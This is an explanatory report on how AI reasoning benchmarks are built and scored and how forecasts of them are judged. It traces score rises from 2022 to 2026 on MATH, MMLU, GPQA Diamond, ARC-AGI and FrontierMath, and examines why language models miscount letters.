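# Progress on AI reasoning benchmarks from 2022 to 2025, and why observers underestimated it

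## What do reasoning benchmarks measure, and how is a forecast scored?

Reasoning benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers use them to compare AI systems by the share of questions each system gets right. The questions come from mathematics contests, university science and everyday situations. Between 2022 and 2025, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, went from failing most of the competition mathematics questions to solving most of them, and they made large gains on many other tests. Many forecasters, researchers and commentators had expected slower progress, though not on every test. To judge how far off they were, readers need to know what a benchmark score means and what a forecaster commits to when predicting one.

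A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that are often part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The software may pick the most likely token or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. With random draws, the same model can give different answers to the same question. A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what follows.

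Testers sometimes read an answer directly from these probabilities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, now known as MMLU. The researchers ended each prompt with the word "Answer:", compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. Other testers let the model write freely and look for the final answer in its text.

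The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score any system has credibly reached by a given date. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. The chance level is 25% for questions with four options, 50% for questions with two, and close to zero when the system must produce a number. A human baseline is the score of some group of people on the same questions.

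### What the tests contain

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one problem, the solver must find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. There is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of different colours, so the answer is seven. A grading program compares only the final answer with the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. A right answer from faulty reasoning therefore earns full credit.

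GSM8K is much easier. Its word problems take two to eight steps, and Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues judged in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a contest whose problems are at MATH's hardest level, and testers also use each year's new exams as a separate benchmark. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, is far harder than both. It contains hundreds of original research-level problems, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), and Epoch AI developed it with over 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025).

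Tests of common sense look trivial by comparison. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built *WinoGrande* with paid online workers. In one question, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver must say which of them has less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel, so the names alone don't reveal it. Each question in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) briefly describes an activity and offers four possible continuations, one of which is right.

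At the other extreme are questions that few people could answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has questions from nearly 1,000 expert contributors, includes one about a small bone embedded near the tail of hummingbirds. The solver must give the number of paired tendons that the bone supports. GPQA Diamond covers only graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as the hardest 198 of GPQA's 448 questions. ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, requires almost no knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

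| Test | Year | Kind of question | Number of questions | Chance level | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2021 | Contest mathematics, written answer | 12,500 (5,000 for testing) | Near 0% | 40% to 90% among students tested by Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MMLU | 2020 | Four options, 57 subjects | 15,908 (14,079 for testing) | 25% | 34.5% for crowd workers, about 89.8% for experts as estimated by Hendrycks and colleagues |
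| GSM8K | 2021 | Grade-school word problems, written answer | 8,500 (about 1,000 for testing) | Near 0% | No standard figure |
| AIME | Yearly contest | Contest mathematics, whole number from 0 to 999 | 15 per paper | 0.1% | Varies with each year's contestants |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | Graduate science, four options | 198 | 25% | 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts, both on the full GPQA |
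| ARC-AGI (first version) | 2019 | Grid puzzles, drawn answer | 800 public, plus hidden sets | Near 0% | Varies with the question set and the people tested |
| FrontierMath | 2024 | Research-level mathematics, written answer | Hundreds | Near 0% | No standard figure |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Expert questions, 24% of them multiple choice | 2,500 public | Under 5% | No standard figure |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | Fill a blank, two options | 43,972 (1,767 for testing) | 50% | 94.0%, by a vote of three workers |
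| HellaSwag | 2019 | Choose an ending, four options | 70,000 (10,000 for testing) | 25% | 95.6%, by a vote of five workers |

"Human level" means something different in nearly every row. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. The 40% comes from a student who dislikes mathematics, and the 90% from a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad who made only arithmetic slips. The expert figure for MMLU is an estimate that combines the results of top test-takers on real professional exams with educated guesses where there were no such results. A majority vote can also score higher than the individual voters. If three people each answer 85% of questions correctly and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time.

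The figures of 65% accuracy for experts and 34% for non-experts come from the full GPQA set. GPQA Diamond contains only the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so neither figure applies to it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a description of shared testing software, nevertheless attributes both to Diamond.

Selection affects models' scores too. Phan and colleagues accepted a written-answer question only if every model they tried had failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one had succeeded. Contributors logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues had a language model write the wrong endings and kept those that a second model could not tell from genuine ones. Sakaguchi and colleagues used an algorithm to discard questions that simple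 classifiers could answer from statistical patterns. Initial scores on these tests were therefore low partly by design, and Phan and colleagues warn that a small rise from near the bottom is weak evidence of progress.

Benchmarks also contain errors and disputed answers. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers, even after the question writers had replied to objections. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close together near the practical maximum that they no longer separate systems. On a test with disputed answers, that maximum may be well below 100%.

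### Why two scores on one test may not be comparable

The number of attempts allowed per problem affects a score more than any other detail a casual reader is likely to miss. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish the share of problems that a model solves in one guess from the share that it solves at least once in 100 guesses. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. Its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% figure describes what the model can sometimes produce, which is much less useful to someone who doesn't know which of the ten answers is right.

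One way to choose is majority voting, in which the tester samples many answers to a question and submits the most frequent. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. If the right answer turns up in 40% of samples and no wrong answer in more than 15%, a large vote will almost always be correct, though a single sample would usually be wrong. But if one particular mistake turns up in 45% of samples, the vote will almost always fail. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a second model, a verifier, to rate 100 candidate solutions and return the highest-rated one.

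Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. Cobbe and colleagues let their models call a calculator, which overrode the models' own arithmetic. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports a much less restricted run on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which then had 50 problems. The system used its developers' own tools and had no limit on model calls or tokens. Epoch AI typed in the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. This makes the result trustworthy, but not directly comparable to a run with standard tools and a token limit.

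The software around the model, called the harness, sets all of this, as well as the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, and how the grader recognises an answer. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the standard MATH prompt contains eight worked examples, and a setting controls whether it shows their solutions or only their answers. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* describes a harness that shuffles the options of GPQA Diamond and marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the right letter. The same harness uses another language model to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and its makers checked that set-up on 249 of the exam's 2,500 questions. None of these choices is wrong, but a gap of a few points between two scores may come from them rather than from the models.

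Scores on the same benchmark sometimes come from different questions. *WinoWhat* (2025) explains that many researchers report WinoGrande results on a separate set of 1,267 questions because the answers to the test set are not public. About 14% of Humanity's Last Exam requires an image, and models that cannot process images are tested on a text-only version. Phan and colleagues also revised that exam after its release. They paid the public to find errors, had students audit a sample, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. Access to the questions also matters, because test items can leak into training data (contamination). *Thinking Machines* recounts that OpenAI had financed FrontierMath and held nearly all its problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, while Epoch AI kept back 50 problems for independent checks.

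Scores on short tests are noisy, even with identical set-ups. If a model's true success rate is p, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, this error is about 13 percentage points on a 15-question AIME paper, 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.7 points on MATH's 5,000 test problems.

### How to read and score a forecast

A single predicted score, such as 40% for next June, doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so forecasting contests often require a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over the possible scores. In an invented example, a forecaster draws a bell curve centred on 40%, with a standard deviation (a measure of its width) of 7.2 points. Her median is 40%, so she thinks the result is as likely to fall above that as below it. Her 80th percentile, the score below which she places 80% of her probability, is 46%.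 Her 5th and 95th percentiles are 28% and 52%, and the range between them is her 90% credible interval. Her 99th percentile is 57%.

If the result is 46%, she missed by six points, but she had given a one-in-five chance to a result at least that high, and regular forecasters see many such misses. If the result is 65%, she had given roughly one chance in 4,000 to anything that high. The result may be a freak event, but it is far more plausible that her curve was wrong.

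A rival forecast might have the same centre as hers but twice the width. A result of 46% is about 1.5 times as likely under her curve as under the rival's, which hardly distinguishes them. A result of 65% is about 46 times as likely under the rival's. That would be strong evidence that her forecast left something out, perhaps a new training method or a much larger budget, or that she trusted the old trend too much, though the result alone wouldn't show which.

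A single result also cannot show that a forecaster is good. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time, and an overconfident forecaster's might contain it only half the time, but either could hit or miss on a single question. Over ten independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would miss with four or more of her 90% intervals only about 1.3% of the time. Forecasts about several AI benchmarks in the same year are not independent, because one advance can raise all the scores at once, so four misses may be little more evidence of overconfidence than one.

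Calibration is also not enough, because a forecaster who always gives very wide intervals with honestly stated probabilities can be calibrated but useless. Contest organisers therefore pay forecasters according to proper scoring rules, formulas that give forecasters the best expected score when they report their real beliefs. One such rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

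Percentage points measure progress poorly near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 90% is 40 points and a rise from 90% to 99% is only nine, but the second removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. Log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6, so the two rises are nearly equal, at 2.2 and 2.4. The scale is symmetric around 50%, so 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, and they do not correct for guessing. Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average, which gives log-odds of about −1.1.

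## How fast did the scores rise?

Between 2021 and the end of 2024, language models went from answering fewer than half of the questions correctly on each of MATH, MMLU, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 to answering most of them correctly. They also made large gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, but still got more than half of the questions on each wrong at the end of that year. The table gives the main scores and their test conditions.

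| Test | Date | Score | System | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | August 2021 | 6.9% | GPT-2, fine-tuned | One answer per problem |
| MATH | June 2022 | 50.3% | Minerva | Majority vote |
| MATH | May 2023 | 69.6% | GPT-4, fine-tuned | Majority vote, 500 problems |
| MATH | September 2024 | 94.8% | o1 | One answer, 500 problems |
| MATH | January 2025 | 97.3% | DeepSeek-R1 | One answer, 500 problems |
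| MMLU | August 2021 | About 44% | GPT-3 | Example questions in the prompt |
| MMLU | June 2022 | About 68% | Chinchilla | Example questions in the prompt |
| MMLU | March 2023 | 86.4% | GPT-4 | Five example questions in the prompt |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | GPT-4 | Example questions in the prompt |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | 77.3% | o1 | One answer |
| GPQA Diamond | December 2024 | 87.7% | o3 preview | OpenAI's own run |
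| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | 0% | GPT-3 | General language model |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | 5% | GPT-4o | General language model |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | 75.7% | o3 preview | 6 samples, about $26 a task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | 87.5% | o3 preview | 1,024 samples, about $4,560 a task |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 2.0% | Best model at launch | Epoch AI's run |
| FrontierMath | December 2024 | 24% | o3 preview | OpenAI's own run |
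| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% | Best model of the year | Epoch AI's figure |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | Best model at launch | No tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | November 2025 | 37.5% | Gemini 3 Pro | No tools |

MATH shows the largest early jump, but the test conditions changed along with the models. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3% with a majority vote over many samples and 33.6% with one answer per problem. The 2023 score of 69.6% also comes from a vote, and from then on testers used only 500 of the 5,000 test problems. The series leaves out the 84.3% that GPT-4 scored in August 2023 with a tool for running code. A short program can solve some contest problems by trying every possible answer, which is not the skill MATH was meant to measure. By January 2025 the best model was missing only 13 or 14 of the 500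 problems, so scores had little room left to rise.

MMLU scores rose more evenly and neared their ceiling sooner. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, within about three points of the estimate for human experts. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's o1 scored only six points higher. It was one of the first reasoning-trained models, which learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering.

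GPT-4 scored only 14 points above chance on GPQA Diamond. When OpenAI tested o1 in September 2024, it also gave the same questions to experts with doctorates. The experts scored 69.7% and o1 scored 77.3%. Their score is a fairer baseline for o1 than the 65% that experts scored on the full GPQA set. Three months later, the preview of o3, o1's successor, scored ten points higher than o1.

### What the ARC-AGI-1 result cost

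According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), language models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. The score then rose sharply within months. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave the o3 preview 100 private tasks at two levels of computation. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one and scored 12 points higher. The dollar figures in the table are ARC Prize's later estimates, based on the price of a related model. For comparison, it had paid people about $5 a task. Two people who attempted the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

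Two facts complicate this jump. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the test's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model, and it scored about 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. So for some time the public could not use any model that matched the record score.

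The 5% for GPT-4o also understates what computers could do in 2024. Programs that tried large numbers of candidate rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, and by the end of 2024 a combination of low-cost contest entries could score 81% on another hidden set. The result was a breakthrough for general language models, which had been far behind special-purpose programs on this test, but a smaller advance over what the best programs of any kind could do.

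### Research mathematics and the Olympiad

FrontierMath has a similar history. Its first scores were around 2%, the o3 preview raised the record to 24% within weeks, and the best model at the end of 2025 scored 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's account of a forecasting survey. But the 24% came from OpenAI's own run. The released o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The two runs used different models, amounts of computation and sets of questions.

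Scores on Humanity's Last Exam began under 10%, partly by design. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without tools in November 2025. In February 2026, the company reported 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which uses much more computation on each question. Both gains are much larger than the small movements near the bottom of the scale that Phan and colleagues warned about.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a tougher test in one respect, because contestants must write full proofs. They get six problems worth seven points each, spread over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, which was a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. However, people first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the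 systems took up to three days on some of them, so the score would not have earned a contestant a medal under the contest's rules.

A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded its model's. A gain of seven points on a new set of six problems is modest evidence of progress by itself. The change in conditions is more impressive, since the later models no longer needed the translation or the extra days.

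### The pace in log-odds

FrontierMath's two rises look similar in percentage points, at 22 and 16.7, but the first was more than three times as large in log-odds.

| Test | Period | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | August 2021 to June 2022 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| MATH | June 2022 to mid-2023 | 19.3 | 0.8 |
| MATH | Mid-2023 to September 2024 | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | August 2021 to June 2022 | 24 | 1.0 |
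| MMLU | June 2022 to March 2023 | 18.4 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | November to December 2024 | 22 | 2.7 |
| FrontierMath | December 2024 to end of 2025 | 16.7 | 0.8 |

On MATH, progress slowed in the second year on either scale. The rise from 6.9% to 50.3% multiplied the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by almost 14, while the rise from 50.3% to 69.6% little more than doubled it. The pace then recovered, and the ratio rose about eightfold from mid-2023 to September 2024.

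FrontierMath scores rose 2.7 units in about six weeks and then 0.8 over the following year. The pattern is similar to the first two years of MATH, except that the first step was much faster. The choice of score matters most here. If the 10% from Epoch AI's own test of the released o3 replaces the 24%, progress looks steady, with a rise of 1.7 units up to April 2025 and 1.8 in the rest of the year. Either way, the total is 3.5 units in about 13 months, slightly more than the 3.4 units that MATH gained in its first two years.

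The older tests have similar problems. MATH scores rose 2.6 units in the first year, but about 0.7 of that came from taking a vote among Minerva's answers. Using single answers, the rise would have been 1.9. MMLU scores also need a correction for guessing. One method subtracts the 25 points expected from chance and divides the result by the remaining 75, so that 44% becomes about 25%. With this correction, MMLU scores rose 1.4 units in the first period and 1.2 in the second, whereas the uncorrected rise was larger in the second.

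The scale is also sensitive near its ends. A move from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 units, almost as much as the gain in MATH's second year, but on a test of 300 problems it takes only three more right answers. A one-unit gain may also not mean the same improvement on different tests. If a test's questions are about equally hard, a small improvement in a model can let it answer most of them at once, and the log-odds rise sharply. The same improvement barely changes the score if the questions range from trivial to nearly impossible. Log-odds are therefore useful for comparing periods on one test under similar conditions, but not for judging whether FrontierMath or MATH recorded the greater advance in ability.

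### A common scale across tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get around that last problem. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and gives each model a single number. The method comes from the statistics of school exams. It assumes that each model has an ability θ, and that each test has a difficulty b and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions, in which the chance of a right answer is

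p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The log-odds of p are then a(θ − b). On an invented test with difficulty b = 140 and slope a = 0.2, a model with ability θ = 130 has log-odds of −2 and scores about 12%. A model at 140 scores 50%, and one at 150 scores 88%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable ability estimates, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

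The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. A ten-point rise equals half the gap between them and can't be read as a percentage.

### Did progress come in steps?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the index to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tests whether one straight line or two joined lines better fit the 17 models that set a new record on release. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. A standard comparison that penalises extra complexity favours the two lines by a factor of 13.5.

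The exact date of the speed-up is very uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly resampled its data many times and repeated the fit, the middle 90% of the estimated dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up is more certain, with a 90% interval for the new rate of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch AI did not compare its two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, so a gradual acceleration could have produced similar results.

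The 2026 study compared eight possible curves by a stricter method. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured how well the curve predicted later models' results, and repeated this as the data grew. Two separate lines, one for reasoning-trained models and one for the rest, gave the best description on three of four measures: the index, a combination of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. On these three measures, the reasoning-trained models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the rest.

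The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such tasks, but it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning-trained models, too little to detect acceleration reliably. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The evidence for acceleration is therefore strong in those subjects, but progress may not have accelerated in work that is harder to check.

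In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning-trained models and 6 for the others. Its fitted lines are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, when the first reasoning-trained models came out. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The line for reasoning-trained models stays nearly straight from then until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. On this index, scores therefore jumped in late 2024 and then rose steadily at a faster rate.

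In the same data, however, much of the acceleration began before o1 appeared, which fits the April date better than the September one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Models without reasoning training then gained nearly eight points between February and October 2024, a pace of about 12 a year. A straight line from GPT-4 to the last of these models averages the nearly flat year with the faster months that followed, so it exaggerates the contrast with reasoning models.

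The flat year also shows in how long each model kept the lead. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. An observer looking at the record in early 2024 would have had some reason to think progress was stalling.

### The newer tests in late 2026

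As the older tests filled up, their makers and others published harder ones. Models have now nearly exhausted several of these as well.

| Test | Launch | Score near launch | Later score | Months from launch | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 | Much more computation per task |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 | 50 problems, later a corrected set of 43 |
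| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 | The two later scores come from different harnesses |

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids of the first version but uses rules that are harder for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public solved each task without training. The released o3 scored no more than about 3% in the spring of 2025. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December, at $2.20 a task. By then the best entry in its open contest had scored 24% on a separate private set, at $0.20 a task. Google later reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

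Tier 4 is FrontierMath's hardest set, and Epoch AI scores it separately. Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026, so the first and last scores come from different versions and can't be compared exactly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The correction can't explain a rise of this size.

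ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs, so it is not simply the share of games won. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

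Part of the later rise in scores came from the harness, the software that runs the model. In July OpenAI reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

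ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for September. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. ARC Prize uses this harness to compare companies' models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The gap between the two results is about 6.4 units in log-odds, larger than the 6.0-unit gap between GPT-5.5's score in May and Astra's Standard score in September.

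Even within the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Oddly, the lowest score came from the "low" setting, well below the 35.2% Astra scored with reasoning switched off. But all of these scores are far above anything from the spring, so the choice of settings changes the measured size of the advance, though it leaves little doubt that there was one.

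Models have reached high scores much sooner after launch on the newer tests than on the old ones. ARC-AGI-1 took 61 months to reach 87.5%, MATH 42 months to reach 94.8% and MMLU 30 months to reach 86.4%. GPQA Diamond took 13 months to reach 87.7%, and ARC-AGI-3 took about five to reach 99.9% on its more generous harness. The difference reflects partly faster progress and partly timing. Scores rise quickly on a test released shortly before a new training method, however hard the test is, and most of ARC-AGI-1's 61 months passed before such a method arrived. On Humanity's Last Exam, which was released after GPQA Diamond, scores without tools were still below 50% after 13 months.

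## Why did language models miscount letters, and what changed?

In the summer of 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score on Olympiad problems, users of popular chatbots were sharing a much simpler failure. Asked "How many r's are in strawberry?", leading models often answered two instead of three. The question became a popular public test of new models. "Strawberry" was apparently also OpenAI's internal name for o1 before its release, according to Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*

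Language models miscounted letters in many words besides "strawberry." In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) took up AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's strawberry example and asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the other eight models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Meta's Llama 3 solved 78.9% of the math problems in GSM8K but counted letters correctly in only 34.6% of the words.

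### What a model receives instead of letters

Before a model processes a word, a program called a tokenizer splits the word into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model uses this number to look up a long list of values it learned in training. The number doesn't show how the token is spelled.

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). To count the r's, the model must have learned that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and then add them up. Other tokenizers split the word differently. GPT-4o's own tokenizer makes the whole word a single token when a space comes before it, and the model then has to know how many r's that token contains.

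Developers accept this drawback because tokens save computation. In an example from Conde and colleagues, GPT-4o produces a short answer in six tokens, but writing it letter by letter would take 25 predictions. Models still learn a good deal about spelling from text that contains misspellings, capitals and words spelled out. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" can often spell the word correctly when asked.

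Researchers have proposed several explanations for the errors. The most popular is that tokens hide the letters from the model. If that is the main cause, showing the letters separately should help. Another is that the training text rarely states how many times a letter occurs in a word, in which case extra training on letter counting should help. It is also possible that the counting itself is the problem, and that a model would lose track of repeated letters even if it could see them. Words with repeated letters should then be the hardest, however the tokenizer splits them.

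### Which words go wrong

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words and to reply with only the counts. They marked a word as wrong if the count for any letter was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

The frequency of a word on the web made almost no difference. Its correlation with errors lay between −0.05 and 0.02 for all eight models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The number of tokens in the word had a weak correlation with errors, between 0.14 and 0.30. Repeated letters had a much stronger one, between 0.45 and 0.72. (The measure here is the number of letters minus the number of different letters, which is two for "strawberry".)

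The models seldom listed a letter that was not in the word, and they usually gave the right count for letters that occurred once. When a letter occurred two or three times, most of the wrong answers were too low. This pattern would be expected if the models defaulted to "one", since most letters in a word appear only once.

Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice inside one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. They found similar error rates and concluded that tokenization is not the main problem. The comparison shows that adding across tokens is about as easy as counting within one. But in both cases the model receives tokens instead of individual letters, so the result doesn't show how well it would count if it received the letters themselves.

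### Showing the letters, and practising

Xu and Ma tried this by forcing the tokenizer to pass each word to the model as single letters and, in other runs, by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. The models did about as well as before, or worse. This is the best evidence that hidden letters are not the whole explanation. But the models had learned to read words in larger pieces, so a string of single letters was unfamiliar input. A model trained on single letters from the start might count better.

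To test whether models miscount letters because training gave them too little experience with letters, Xu and Ma spelled out film reviews and Twitter messages letter by letter and asked for the sentiment of each. Accuracy fell only slightly, so they rejected that explanation. Their conclusion seems too quick, because a model can judge the tone of a review from a few recognisable words without counting anything.

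Conde and colleagues tested the effect of practice more directly. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 words. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the correct r-counts for a different set of 7,790 words. Its error rate on the original words fell to 0.74%, although its tokenizer had not changed. So tokens do not prevent accurate counting, and a lack of practice explains many of the errors.

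It is less clear what the model learned from this practice. Errors in counting m's fell from 11.8% to 1.6%, though the extra training had covered only r's, which suggests that the model did more than memorise the number of r's in each token. But it does not seem to have learned to count letters in general, because errors in counting a's barely moved, from 13.0% to 12.6%.

### Why researchers disagree about tokens

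Much of the disagreement comes from using different tasks. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) gave seven models counting questions and position questions, such as where the last n in "cinnamon" is. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but found its first occurrence 44% of the time and its last occurrence 32% of the time.

For counting questions, the number of tokens had almost no relation to whether the answer was right, with an average correlation of −0.05. The number of times the letter occurred had a correlation of −0.31, which supports Fu and colleagues. For position questions, however, the strongest predictor of an error by GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, was the length of the token that contained the letter. This makes sense because locating a letter requires information about the order of the letters inside the token, and a longer token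 hides more of them.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case that tokenization causes miscounting. In their main counting task, models count all the characters in a word rather than the occurrences of one letter. With reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7% on one-token English words to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, it fell from 100% to 75%.

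These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because words with more tokens are also longer, and grouping words by token count doesn't separate the two effects. The English words in the test averaged 3.2 characters per token, so a six-token word would have about 19 letters. Long words are hard in any case. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily as words grew beyond ten letters.

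A better comparison in the same study uses random strings of letters with the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers cut these strings into smaller pieces, averaging about 1.9 characters, so each piece hides less of the spelling. If unfamiliar text were the problem, the random strings should have been harder. Across all the tasks, models and settings, Larni and colleagues found the random strings significantly easier in 23 comparisons and significantly harder in 2, with no significant difference in the other 172. The paper is a preprint without published code, and its reference list credits the study by Fu and colleagues to other people, so its results need confirmation.

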